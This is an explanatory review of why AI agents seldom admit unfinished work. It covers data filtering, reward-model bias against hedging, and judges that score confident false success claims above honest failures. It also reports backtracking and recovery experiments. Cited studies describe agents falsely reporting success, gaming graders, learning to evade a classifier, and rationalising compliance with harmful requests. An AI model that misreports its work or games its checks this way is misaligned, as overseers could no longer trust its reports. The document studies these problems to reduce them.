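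In most of the discarded WebShop runs, the right product existed and the teacher missed it, so the agent should not have given up. Fewer tasks are infeasible, meaning that nobody could complete them with the tools and permissions available, and developers try to avoid creating them. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from 100,000 large code changes that programmers had made in 10,000 software projects, so every task has a known solution. Some tasks will still be broken by accident, for instance because of a faulty test. Rejection sampling removes any task the teacher cannot solve, which Zhang and colleagues count as a benefit. That is sensible if the aim is to teach programming, but the broken tasks were also the most likely place in the data for an agent to learn when to report that something cannot be done.

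Partial successes are removed too. Zhang and colleagues made harder problems by joining five tasks into one, and they gave a reward only if all the tests passed. A run that completed four parts and said the fifth was unfinished would therefore count as a failure.

Other filters remove runs in which the agent met an obstacle. *TOUCAN* (2025), a dataset of 1.5 million tool-using trajectories, excluded runs in which a tool returned a failure. *LAM SIMULATOR* (2025) kept a run only if it had no errors or if the agent fixed each error with its next action. If an agent's publishing command failed for lack of permission, *TOUCAN* would exclude the run whatever the agent did afterwards, and *LAM SIMULATOR* would exclude it unless the agent's next action published the file.

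*SWE-Master* (2026), on training software agents, compared two ways of choosing among successful runs. Dropping every problem on which all attempts had passed or all had failed raised the share of issues the trained agent resolved from 54.2% to 57.8%. Both versions used only successful runs, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing problems of medium difficulty, not of removing failed attempts.

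Slinko and colleagues tested whether removing failures helps. They trained one copy of a model on 5,000 successful runs and another on those runs plus 5,000 failed ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, the first copy solved 30.9% and the second 28.5%. A third copy, trained only on 5,000 failed runs, also solved 28.5%, up from 7.0% before this training. So a model can learn most of the same skill from failed runs as from successful ones, and leaving failures in lowers the score only slightly. The experiment measured only solved bugs, not how honestly the models reported their failures.

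### Methods that reuse failed runs

Failed runs are expensive to produce and partly useful, so researchers have found several ways to reuse them. Most of the methods below aim to raise success rates.

Slinko and colleagues keep the whole run as context, but don't train the new model on steps that a second model, the critic, labels as harmful. The new model can therefore learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. It solved 32.2% of bugs, compared with 30.9% for a model trained only on successful runs.

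Lan and colleagues restart their agent from points partway through the teacher's failed runs. If the agent can succeed from there, the teacher's earlier actions were probably helpful, so the researchers add them to the training data. In WebShop, the added actions included going to the next page of results and backing out of a wrong choice. The method succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 53.6% for ordinary rejection sampling.

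A stronger model can also correct a weaker one during a task. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the stronger model point out errors and supply corrections. The resulting text includes something like an admission, in which the agent writes that its last action did not fit the request. But Chen and colleagues kept only the 708 runs that then completed the task. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a large language model, reports a similar method of finding bad decisions in failed runs and replacing them with corrected continuations. Both methods produce examples of recovery, and *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design training data, defines recovery trajectories as ones that go on to complete the task.

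Ding rewrites the request to fit what the agent did in a failed run. Suppose a user wants a supplier below a certain price, and the agent checks seven suppliers and picks one that is slightly too expensive. The agent has failed at that task, but its comparison of the suppliers is sound. One model writes a new request that the run satisfies, a second model checks the match, and the pair enters the training data as a success. On two sets of agent tasks, this method improved results by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone.

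The new request must not refer to the original one, so the data no longer shows the point where the agent should have told the user that nothing met the price limit. In the rule-based version of the method, Ding also discards any run whose failure falls under "tool error", which would probably include the failed publishing command.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, pair each failed run with a better run on the same task, then train the agent so that the better run becomes more likely and the failed one less likely. The training treats the failed run as a single unit, so if it ended with an admission of failure, the admission becomes less likely along with the mistakes that led to it.

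Two further projects train a separate monitor, rather than the agent, to decide when to give up. *StopLoss* (2026) labels every stretch of a failed run "abort" and trains its monitor to predict that label from the agent's last three actions and their results. The monitor ends the run when the predicted risk is high enough. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a similar classifier that saves energy on laptops and other personal devices by ending hopeless runs early. With either method, the agent itself doesn't learn when to stop or how to explain to the user what went wrong.

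The table shows what would happen under each method to a failed run that ended with an honest admission.

| Method | Use of the failed run | What happens to the admission |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | None | Discarded |
| Slinko and colleagues | Steps not marked harmful | Kept if the critic lets it pass |
| Lan and colleagues | Actions from which the agent can go on to succeed | Discarded |
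| Chen and colleagues | Errors followed by a correction and success | Discarded |
| Ding | Whole run, under a new request | Discarded, or recast as success at something else |
| Song and colleagues | Whole run, as the worse of a pair | Made less likely |
| *StopLoss* and *AgentStop* | Training for a separate monitor | Never shown to the agent as an example |

None of these methods treats an admission of failure as the correct ending, though the one used by Slinko and colleagues could keep some admissions by accident. Their critic is instructed to imagine the shortest correct path to a solution and to mark steps that lead away from it as harmful. "I could not fix this bug" is not on that path, but the critic might mark it as merely unnecessary, and unnecessary steps are kept for training. A confident submission of a faulty repair could be kept just as easily, because the critic is not told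 whether the run succeeded and found only 28% of the steps that human reviewers had marked as harmful.

In one comparison, Ding put a note before each failed run in the training data saying that the following attempt had failed. This improved results by only 0.4 to 0.8 points over training on the same failures without a note. But the note came from the developer and appeared at the start, so the agent still had no example of reaching a dead end and saying so. The test also counted only completed tasks, so admitting failure on the others did not raise the score.

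Changing the rule to keep every run whose final report is true would also keep runs in which an agent stops work on something it might have finished. In the worked example, the change would add eight honest admissions of failure to the eight successes. Four would come from the impossible task, but on average 3.2 would come from the task with a 20% success rate and 0.8 from the easy one. Keeping only the four from the impossible task requires knowing which task is impossible, and repeated failure is poor evidence of that. A teacher that solves a task 20% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it eight times in a row, and one that solves it 5% of the time has a 66% chance. Some developers avoid the problem by making tasks impossible on purpose, for example by withholding a tool that the request needs.

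### Refusals and statements of inability

Assistant training data contains many examples of assistants not doing what the user asked. In the supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter version of the Olmo 3 reasoning model, three safety datasets supply 89,642 of about 2.27 million examples, or 4%. Refusal is a plausible response in these examples, but this is not an exact count of refusals because some of the requests may deserve an answer.

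Safety refusals are a poor guide to agents that get stuck, so the data for the tool-using version of Olmo 3 is more relevant. It includes SimFC, a set of about 200,000 trajectories. The tools came from existing datasets and public servers, and language models generated the user's requests, the tools' responses and the assistant's replies. The developers wrote their instructions so that the set would include refusals "due to inadequate information or tools". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 data, lists 2.1 million supervised examples, of which 227,579 are examples of tool use, and SimFC makes up most of those.

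*MidTool* (2026) is another case besides Olmo 3. It describes synthetic data for a stage between pretraining and supervised training, including trajectories in which necessary information is missing. The claim that assistant data rarely shows an assistant saying "I can't" is therefore false as a general statement.

It may still be true, more narrowly, that assistants in the data often decline at the outset but rarely stop midway. An assistant can see that it lacks a tool by reading its tool list before it tries anything. To stop midway, it has to act, meet an obstacle, perhaps try another route, and then report that the work is unfinished.

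The make-up of the Olmo 3 tool data fits this narrower claim. The developers deliberately included refusals in SimFC, but only 23.8% of its trajectories involve more than one exchange with a tool for a single request, so most leave little room for an agent to get stuck partway. These longer runs are more common among the 29,200 trajectories recorded with real tools, reaching 76% in the web search portion, for which the developers had selected questions with verifiable answers.

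The data may still contain midway stops, since about 47,600 SimFC trajectories have several steps and some may end with the assistant explaining that a tool's result has made the request impossible. *Olmo 3* does not report how many do, but the data is public, so anyone could count them.

As with human writing, the share of stuck agents that give up matters more than the total number of refusals, and outcome filters directly reduce that share. Under the rule in *LAM SIMULATOR*, every agent in the training data that meets an error fixes it with its next action, so the share that gives up after an error is zero. Adding a few hundred runs in which the agent met an error and ended with an honest report would raise that share, while adding refusals of dangerous requests would not.

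## Whether raters and graders reward an admission of failure

Even when filtering leaves many admissions of failure in the training data, raters and graders can still teach a model to prefer a confident claim to an honest "I couldn't". Most of the evidence concerns a related behavior, hedging, in which a model answers a question but says that it is unsure.

### Human raters

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, that developers had used to train an open reward model. They searched the texts for expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe"). Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. Raters liked texts with neither kind of expression best, and they chose texts that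 expressed uncertainty 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

These differences are small. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so texts with a hedge were chosen 47% of the time (4.47/(4.47 + 5.02)). Raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong rather than for hedging. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty 53%. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, we can't tell from the counts why raters rejected them.

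The same study compared models from different stages of training, which bears more directly on the argument from scarcity. The researchers asked three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to answer questions and say how certain they were. The base model and the model trained on supervised examples both hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The model that had also gone through preference training expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions, although that comparison cannot separate the effects of supervised training from those of preference training.

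The base models leaned away from overconfidence. This counts against human text as the source, because base models learn from little else and should show its influence most clearly. However, these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the result covers only hedging. People could often write "I think" and "perhaps" but still rarely admit that a job is unfinished.

### From labels to reward models

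Developers usually train a reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will choose. If the scores differ by *d*, the model expects raters to prefer the higher-scoring response with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

A gap of 0 means raters would split evenly, and a gap of 3 means about 95% of them would choose the higher-scoring response.

Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. On the usual scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones, which would correspond to a gap of less than 0.2. This comparison probably exaggerates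 the mismatch, because the reward model was given little besides the opening phrase, while a hedge in the preference data may be a few words in a long text that differs from the alternative in many other ways.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how numerical confidence scores affect reward models' preferences. They took pairs of good and bad responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a confidence score between 0 and 10 to each response. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the response was bad. The models chose bad responses over good ones much more often when the bad ones had high confidence scores and the good ones had low scores.

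Raters are unlikely to have taught the models this preference directly because, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets generally contain no such numbers. The models must have generalized from something else. It may have been the raters' mild dislike of hedging or, since reward models usually start out as language models, the text they learned from before they were trained to score responses. The experiment does not rule out the second possibility, which would make human writing a partial cause after all.

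The bias is fairly easy to correct. Leng and colleagues trained reward models further on altered pairs, without new human labels, so that high confidence raised the score of a good response and lowered the score of a bad one. They then used a corrected reward model to train an assistant with 8 billion parameters. On grade-school math problems, the assistant's stated confidence matched its results more closely than after ordinary training, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 percentage points.

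Newer reward models still penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others plain. A sensible reward model that can do the task would rank the four possibilities in this order:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong.

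All five reward models tended to break this order. Hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy, meaning how often they scored the correct answer above a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 9.4 to 30.6 points for individual models. On grade-school math, the model that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one in nearly three quarters of cases.

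The models also mostly preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, which rewards bluffing. The one exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favored the hedged version 63% of the time on one of the four question sets.

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested had the smallest drop of the five, 9.4 points. It picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedging, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The small drop therefore doesn't show that it was the fairest.

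Fein and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it. The penalty for hedging nearly disappeared in most of the models, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty was evidently not necessary for ranking responses well. The study did not trace the bias back to the labels, so it does not show how much raters contributed to it.

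The clearest evidence that human raters and reward models differ comes from research on features other than admissions of failure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make responses longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. They compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. On average, these features correlated weakly and negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

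Some of these preferences had a basis in the training labels. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The models exaggerated this slight preference and disagreed with people in more than half of the test cases. Raters had chosen responses with lists more often, 65.5% of the time, and the models stayed much closer to human judgment on those. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test hedging, but the results on hedging look similar, with a slight tendency in the labels and a much stronger one in the reward model.

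| Bias | Human labels | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Against hedging | Slight: hedges in 5.02% of rejected and 4.47% of chosen texts | Strong: hedging a correct answer costs 22.6 points of accuracy on average |
| For high confidence scores | Datasets generally contain no such scores | Consistent, for good and bad responses |
| For jargon | Slight: raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time | Strong: models disagreed with people in over half of test cases |
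| For lists | Clear: raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time | Mostly in line with people: about 15% disagreement |

### Model judges of agents' work

Reading the full record of an agent's attempt is slow, so developers often ask another language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested such judges on reports of unfinished work, so it is better evidence about admitting failure than studies of hedging are.

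Besides AppWorld, the study used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed, so a false claim to have issued a refund can be detected. The data covered 9,876 attempts by agents from eight model families, and 1,730 of them failed. A search for typical phrases in the closing messages classed 616 of the failures as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

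Agents therefore admitted 44% of their failures, if handing the customer to a human or asking whether to proceed counts as an admission. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking that it had. They made up 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, but tau2-bench has only one such setting, and it differs from the others in other ways.

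In the same study, five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged a sample of attempts under five different sets of instructions. The measure of performance was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen true success. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help, so a lack of information alone does not explain the low scores.

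The judges did worse still when comparing false successes with honest failures. Both had failed, so an unbiased judge should have scored them about equally, for an AUROC of 0.5. The actual AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning the judges rated the honest failure as worse in 70–82% of pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, attempts with confident closing language scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than those that admitted failure. If a developer used these judges to score an agent during training, an agent that had failed would usually get a higher score by claiming success.

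Removing the closing messages did not solve the problem. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to other software, the best AUROC was 0.54. The judges took a long, complicated list as a sign that the agent had completed the task, even if it had only looked things up.

Much simpler programs did better. A classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, and one trained on sequences of software calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld. If people reviewed the 10% of tau2-bench attempts that the word-frequency classifier rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best judge's ratings.

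The classifier is useful for monitoring but risky as a training signal. Half of the attempts it flagged at this rate were not false successes, so penalizing agents based on its flags would punish many that had done the work. Its AUROC also fell below 0.7 when it was transferred between the airline and shop domains, because it relied on vocabulary specific to each. An agent trained against such a classifier might learn to avoid the words that trigger it and continue making false claims.

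All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may be harder to fool. The question a judge is asked also matters. In *MCAIR* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged whether an agent's final answer disclosed a problem with the task or hid it. It agreed with human labels on 96.6% of 584 answers. Its results were similar for honest and misleading answers, and it did worse mainly on vague ones. Every example came from a setting designed around a failure, so the judge never had to determine whether the agent had succeeded. A model judge may well be able to reward honest reports if another check first establishes that the task failed.

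Graders would have many false claims to catch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that 59–96% of incomplete runs were misleading, depending on the model. Some newer tests do count false claims. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) scores them separately from completion, including cases such as an agent reporting an order it never placed.

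### What a false claim earns

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and must choose what to report. Admitting failure scores 0. A false claim of success scores 0 if the grader catches it, which happens 90% of the time, and 1 otherwise. Claiming success therefore scores 0.1 on average, which is higher than the score for admitting failure.

A penalty can reverse this. Let *p* be the chance that a false claim passes and *L* the penalty for each one caught. The claim is worth

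*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which falls below zero when *L* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 the penalty must exceed 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It rises quickly as the grader gets worse, to 1 if half of all false claims pass and 9 if nine in ten do. A judge that can barely distinguish false successes from true ones may be close to the bad end of this range.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same arithmetic to explain why models invent facts. They show that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. Setting *t* to 0.1 gives the penalty of 0.11.

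Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks only whether an agent's software repair passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing an invented fact.

A test like SWE-bench rewards agents for submitting something, since even a doubtful repair may pass. It does not reward a false report itself, because the agent's closing message does not affect the score. This grading encourages agents to keep going but gives them no incentive to be either honest or dishonest. A judge that reads the closing message, however, can reward dishonesty directly.

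Benchmarks also shape models only indirectly, through the changes developers choose to keep. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrated this by testing four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. They made each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This cut errors in all four but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who compares models by accuracy would therefore reject the method. When they told the models that each mistake would lose a point, and scored them that way, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

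However, the models still guessed too often when told the penalty. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra step, so they would have done better by not answering any questions. This is consistent with a tendency formed in training that new instructions only partly change.

In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues argue against relying on better training data. They prove that a base model will produce false statements even if its training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know". A base model learns to give answers about as often as they appear in that text, but it has no pattern from which to work out a fact such as an obscure person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof concerns base models and isolated facts,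 so it gives no reason to think that adding examples would fail to teach an agent to report a permission error, which the agent can read on its screen.

That difference also affects the incentives. A model answering a quiz usually cannot check its answer before submitting it, so a penalty for mistakes makes it withhold some correct answers. An agent can often check its work first. If it can see whether the file is online, it loses nothing by trying, checking the result and admitting failure only if the attempt did not work, so a penalty on false claims need not make it give up early. An agent that cannot check is in the same position as the model taking the quiz, and a penalty of 9 would make it report failure unless it was at least 90% sure of success.

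### Hedging and unfinished work

An agent can admit failure without hedging. It might say "the file is not online, because this account lacks permission" rather than "the file may be online, but I'm not sure." Raters who dislike hedging might not mind such an admission, or they might mark it down because the user did not get what they asked for. We can't tell from research on hedging which reaction is more common.

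Studies of how people respond to refusals are somewhat more relevant. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Where refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but satisfaction across all responses was still slightly lower than among people who saw no refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studied refusals on safety grounds, found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative.

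These results suggest that people would rather have an explanation and part of what they wanted than a bare "no". An agent that finishes four parts of a job and explains why it could not do the fifth gives them both. But the participants were reacting to a system that declined a request, not one that left work half-finished.

There seems to be no published study in which people choose between an honest report of an unfinished task and a false report that it is complete. In a closely related questionnaire from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people judge how serious five kinds of agent failure would be and how easily they would notice each one, but they do not rate competing reports.

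Whether raters reward an admission of failure probably depends on whether they can check the claims. Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which people saw hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. One group saw only the opening words of each answer and got no feedback. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on ones that expressed certainty, and looked up hedged answers about 90% of the time. People would presumably trust a false report in plain words as much as a plain answer.

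Other players saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the AI. When its hedges were accurate, these players relied on 94% of its confident answers and 7% of its hedged ones in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. The feedback strengthened a habit people already had. A rater who compares two closing messages without looking at the database gets no such feedback, and would probably believe a confident false report.

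## What models learn from text that includes mistakes and recoveries

Researchers can test whether missing examples matter by adding them to the data and training a second model on it. Several groups have done this with text in which someone makes a mistake or reaches a dead end and then tries another way. Most used small models and artificial puzzles, because a program can generate as many mistakes on such puzzles as the researchers want.

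### Searches with the dead ends left in

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a few numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, one solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A player who starts with 44 − 36 = 8 and 74 − 8 = 66 is left with 24 and 66, which cannot make 18, and has to go back.

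Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used this game to compare two kinds of training text. Simple search programs attempted 500,000 problems and recorded every step, including the wrong turns. One model with 250 million parameters learned from these records, and another of the same size learned from only the best solution to each problem. On new problems, the model trained on searches reached the target 51.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on best solutions.

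An answer counted as correct if it contained a right path anywhere, so the search model could try several routes, while the other model committed to one. But trying another route after a wrong step is also what the search records taught, and a model that has seen only clean solutions has no examples of it.

Only 57% of the searches reached the target, so more than 214,000 of the search model's training examples ended in failure. The failed searches just stop, with no closing admission that they found nothing. Stopping was also the wrong decision every time, because all 500,000 problems had solutions. The researchers later improved the model in two ways, one of which was to train it only on its own correct searches. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of problems on which the original searches had failed.

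*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer and larger model on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model reached 50.4% accuracy when trained on examples with backtracking and 29.4% when trained on correct solutions alone. Before either kind of training, it backtracked often but solved nothing, so backtracking helps little unless the next attempt is better. Backtracking helped with only about 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that no model but the one trained on it could solve. Much of the benefit must have come from making better moves in the first place.

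### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied mistakes that the writer corrects immediately. They used computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. For example, the number of backpacks in a school depends on how many film studios it has and how many bags are in each. A solver has to work out each quantity before using it to calculate another. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before the values it depends on are known.

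The researchers added this mistake to the training solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, they inserted the opening words of a premature step, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. They trained some models from scratch on this text and others on clean solutions. The total amount of training text was the same for both, so the text with mistakes covered fewer problems.

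One test used problems that needed 23 operations, while the training problems had needed at most 15. Accuracy rose from 78% after training on clean solutions to 95% after training on solutions where the probability of a planted mistake was 50%.

Ye and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without changing the training text. They built a detector that used the internal activity of a model trained on clean solutions to recognize premature steps with 99% accuracy. Whenever it found one, the system deleted the sentence and generated another, up to ten times per solution. This raised the model's accuracy only to 80%, so detecting a mistake and trying again at random worked much less well than learning to correct it.

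The models trained on mistakes rarely made any. With a 20% chance of a planted mistake at each step, and the same chance of another after each mistake, training solutions averaged 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25 mistakes per step, or four in a 16-step solution. The trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step was still the more likely continuation at every point, so a model that favors likely continuations will usually produce it.

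The same effect could make a shortage of giving up worse. In the earlier calculation, a model trained on accounts of 100 people stuck on someone else's task, 5 of whom gave up, learned to give up 5% of the time. If it then always chose the most likely continuation, it would never give up. Agents usually run with some randomness, which would weaken this effect, but giving up could still be much rarer in their behavior than in the text.

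On the problems they got wrong, the models trained on mistakes kept going back and trying again until they failed. This fits their training data, in which a correction followed every mistake and no solution ended with the writer saying they were stuck.

The timing of the training also mattered. Ye and colleagues trained models on the text with mistakes after they had learned from clean solutions, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters. Accuracy did not improve significantly. Retraining all the parameters did improve it, but took about as much text as the original training.

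Detecting mistakes was much easier to learn than correcting them. In about 60% of cases where a model trained only on error-free solutions made its first mistake, its internal activity already marked the step as premature. Honest stopping may be closer to detection than to correction, since an agent without permission to publish a file only has to recognize the problem and report it. If so, developers could teach it with much less data than recovery needs, though Ye and colleagues did not test this.

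### What reinforcement learning has to start from

These models learned by copying text, but developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on graded tasks. Gandhi and colleagues tested how the two kinds of training interact in the same study that counted backtracking in mathematical text. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

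Qwen checked its results and backtracked more often than Llama from the start, and did so even more as its scores rose. To find out whether this explained the gap, the researchers "primed" Llama with a short round of supervised training on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did about as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when every solution in the priming data was wrong, as long as the solutions contained the same behaviors.

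Two controls ruled out the possibility that longer output alone would have improved Llama's results. The reasoning in the priming data was empty in one and filled to the usual length with meaningless placeholders in the other. Llama stayed at 30–35% with both.

Priming on Countdown solutions might teach a trick that works only in Countdown, so the researchers also tried further pretraining Llama on more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that were rich in the useful habits, and a control set that showed almost none. Another model rewrote both sets in the same question, thought and answer format, and each came to 8.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tiny for pretraining. Llama matched Qwen after pretraining on the first set and reinforcement learning on Countdown, but it improved little with the control set.

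Ye and colleagues needed far more text to teach correction after pretraining. One likely reason is that their models had been pretrained only on text without mistakes, while Llama had been pretrained on large amounts of ordinary writing, including some backtracking.

This is the best evidence that a shortage in human text can limit what a model later learns. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that already appears in successful attempts. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes a similar limit on harder puzzles such as Sudoku, where reinforcement learning failed both alone and after a warm-up on short worked solutions.

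The reason is visible in a simplified calculation. Suppose that an agent that gets stuck either stops and says so, with probability *q*, or carries on. Stopping earns an average score of *S* and carrying on earns *C*, so the agent's overall average is

*qS* + (1 − *q*)*C*.

Training adjusts an internal number *θ* that determines *q*, with *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). The slope of the average score with respect to *θ*, which sets the size and direction of the adjustment, is

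*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *C*).

When *q* is close to zero, the whole product is too, no matter how highly the developer scores an honest stop. In practice, the training method learns from a sample of attempts and can reward an honest stop only if the sample contains one. If *q* is 0.1%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing at least one.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. Networks could learn chess and Go from random play because random moves sometimes win a game. Random words would almost never form a clear report of a permission error, but a language model starts from something much better than random words.

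The last factor, *S* − *C*, matters just as much. If the grader checks only completion, *S* is 0 and *C* is above 0 whenever carrying on has some chance of passing, so training makes stopping rarer. On a task that no attempt can pass, both choices score 0 and the agent learns nothing about either. Priming an agent with honest stops would therefore not be enough, because this kind of reinforcement learning would gradually remove them.

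Something similar happened in the Countdown experiment. One version of the priming data contained backtracking, checking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two habits.

If an honest stop instead scores 0.3, training favors stopping only when continuing would score less than 0.3 on average, counting any false reports that fool the grader. A higher score for stopping would also teach the agent to abandon tasks it could have finished.

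Scarcity matters less at this stage if agents already stop and admit failure often. In the tests of customer-service and app agents described earlier, agents admitted 44% of their failures, so *q* was far from zero. In such settings, reinforcement learning would have plenty of honest reports to strengthen, and the main thing missing is a reward for them.

### Recovery and persistence

Developers who put mistakes back into training data usually add examples in which someone makes a mistake, notices it, tries another approach and succeeds. These examples teach a model to keep working when it runs into trouble.

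Adding text that includes mistakes and recoveries can make giving up rarer in the training data. Suppose a developer adds 900 successful recoveries to the 100 invented cases of people stuck on someone else's task. The share that gives up falls from 5% to 0.5%, even though all the original examples remain. The complaint that training data contains too few mistakes is therefore separate from the complaint that it contains too few people giving up, and addressing the first can make the second worse.

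Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a habit of persistence can spread beyond its original setting. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, they trained base models on about 20,000 math problems with long written reasoning that included exploration and backtracking, and kept only correct answers. A comparison set had the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning.

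They then gave the models harmful requests. Training on the long reasoning made all three models much more likely to comply, while training on the solutions alone had a far smaller effect. Models that had often refused at once now began with a warning, gave a reason to help (for instance, that the request was educational) and then complied. A search for typical phrases found this kind of rationalizing in 67.3% of responses after training on the long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 6.3% before either kind of training.

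Ren and colleagues suggest that the reasoning examples teach a general tendency to seek workable paths and persist through obstacles, and that the model then treats its refusal as another obstacle. This would also explain why an agent works around a missing permission. But it is a hypothesis, and the experiment does not isolate backtracking from other features of long reasoning. Extra reasoning may just give a model more opportunity to reverse its initial decision. Refusing a harmful request is also different from stopping midway through a harmless one.

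Another experiment in the same study shows that such habits can carry over to other tasks. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,000 Countdown problems with long reasoning raised its accuracy on a standard set of math problems from 77.8% to 91.5%, though the game teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Scores on a test of following explicit instructions fell by 2.5 to 11.5 points in all three models. This drop could matter for agents, whose instructions often limit how they may finish a task.

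### Agents trained to recover

By 2026, researchers were building recovery data for agents that operate real software. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected failures from agents using desktop applications. In one, an agent that had to repeat a user's usual food order failed to open the order history, built on that mistake for 40 steps and falsely reported that it had finished. In another, an agent wrongly believed that a command was still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of allowed actions.

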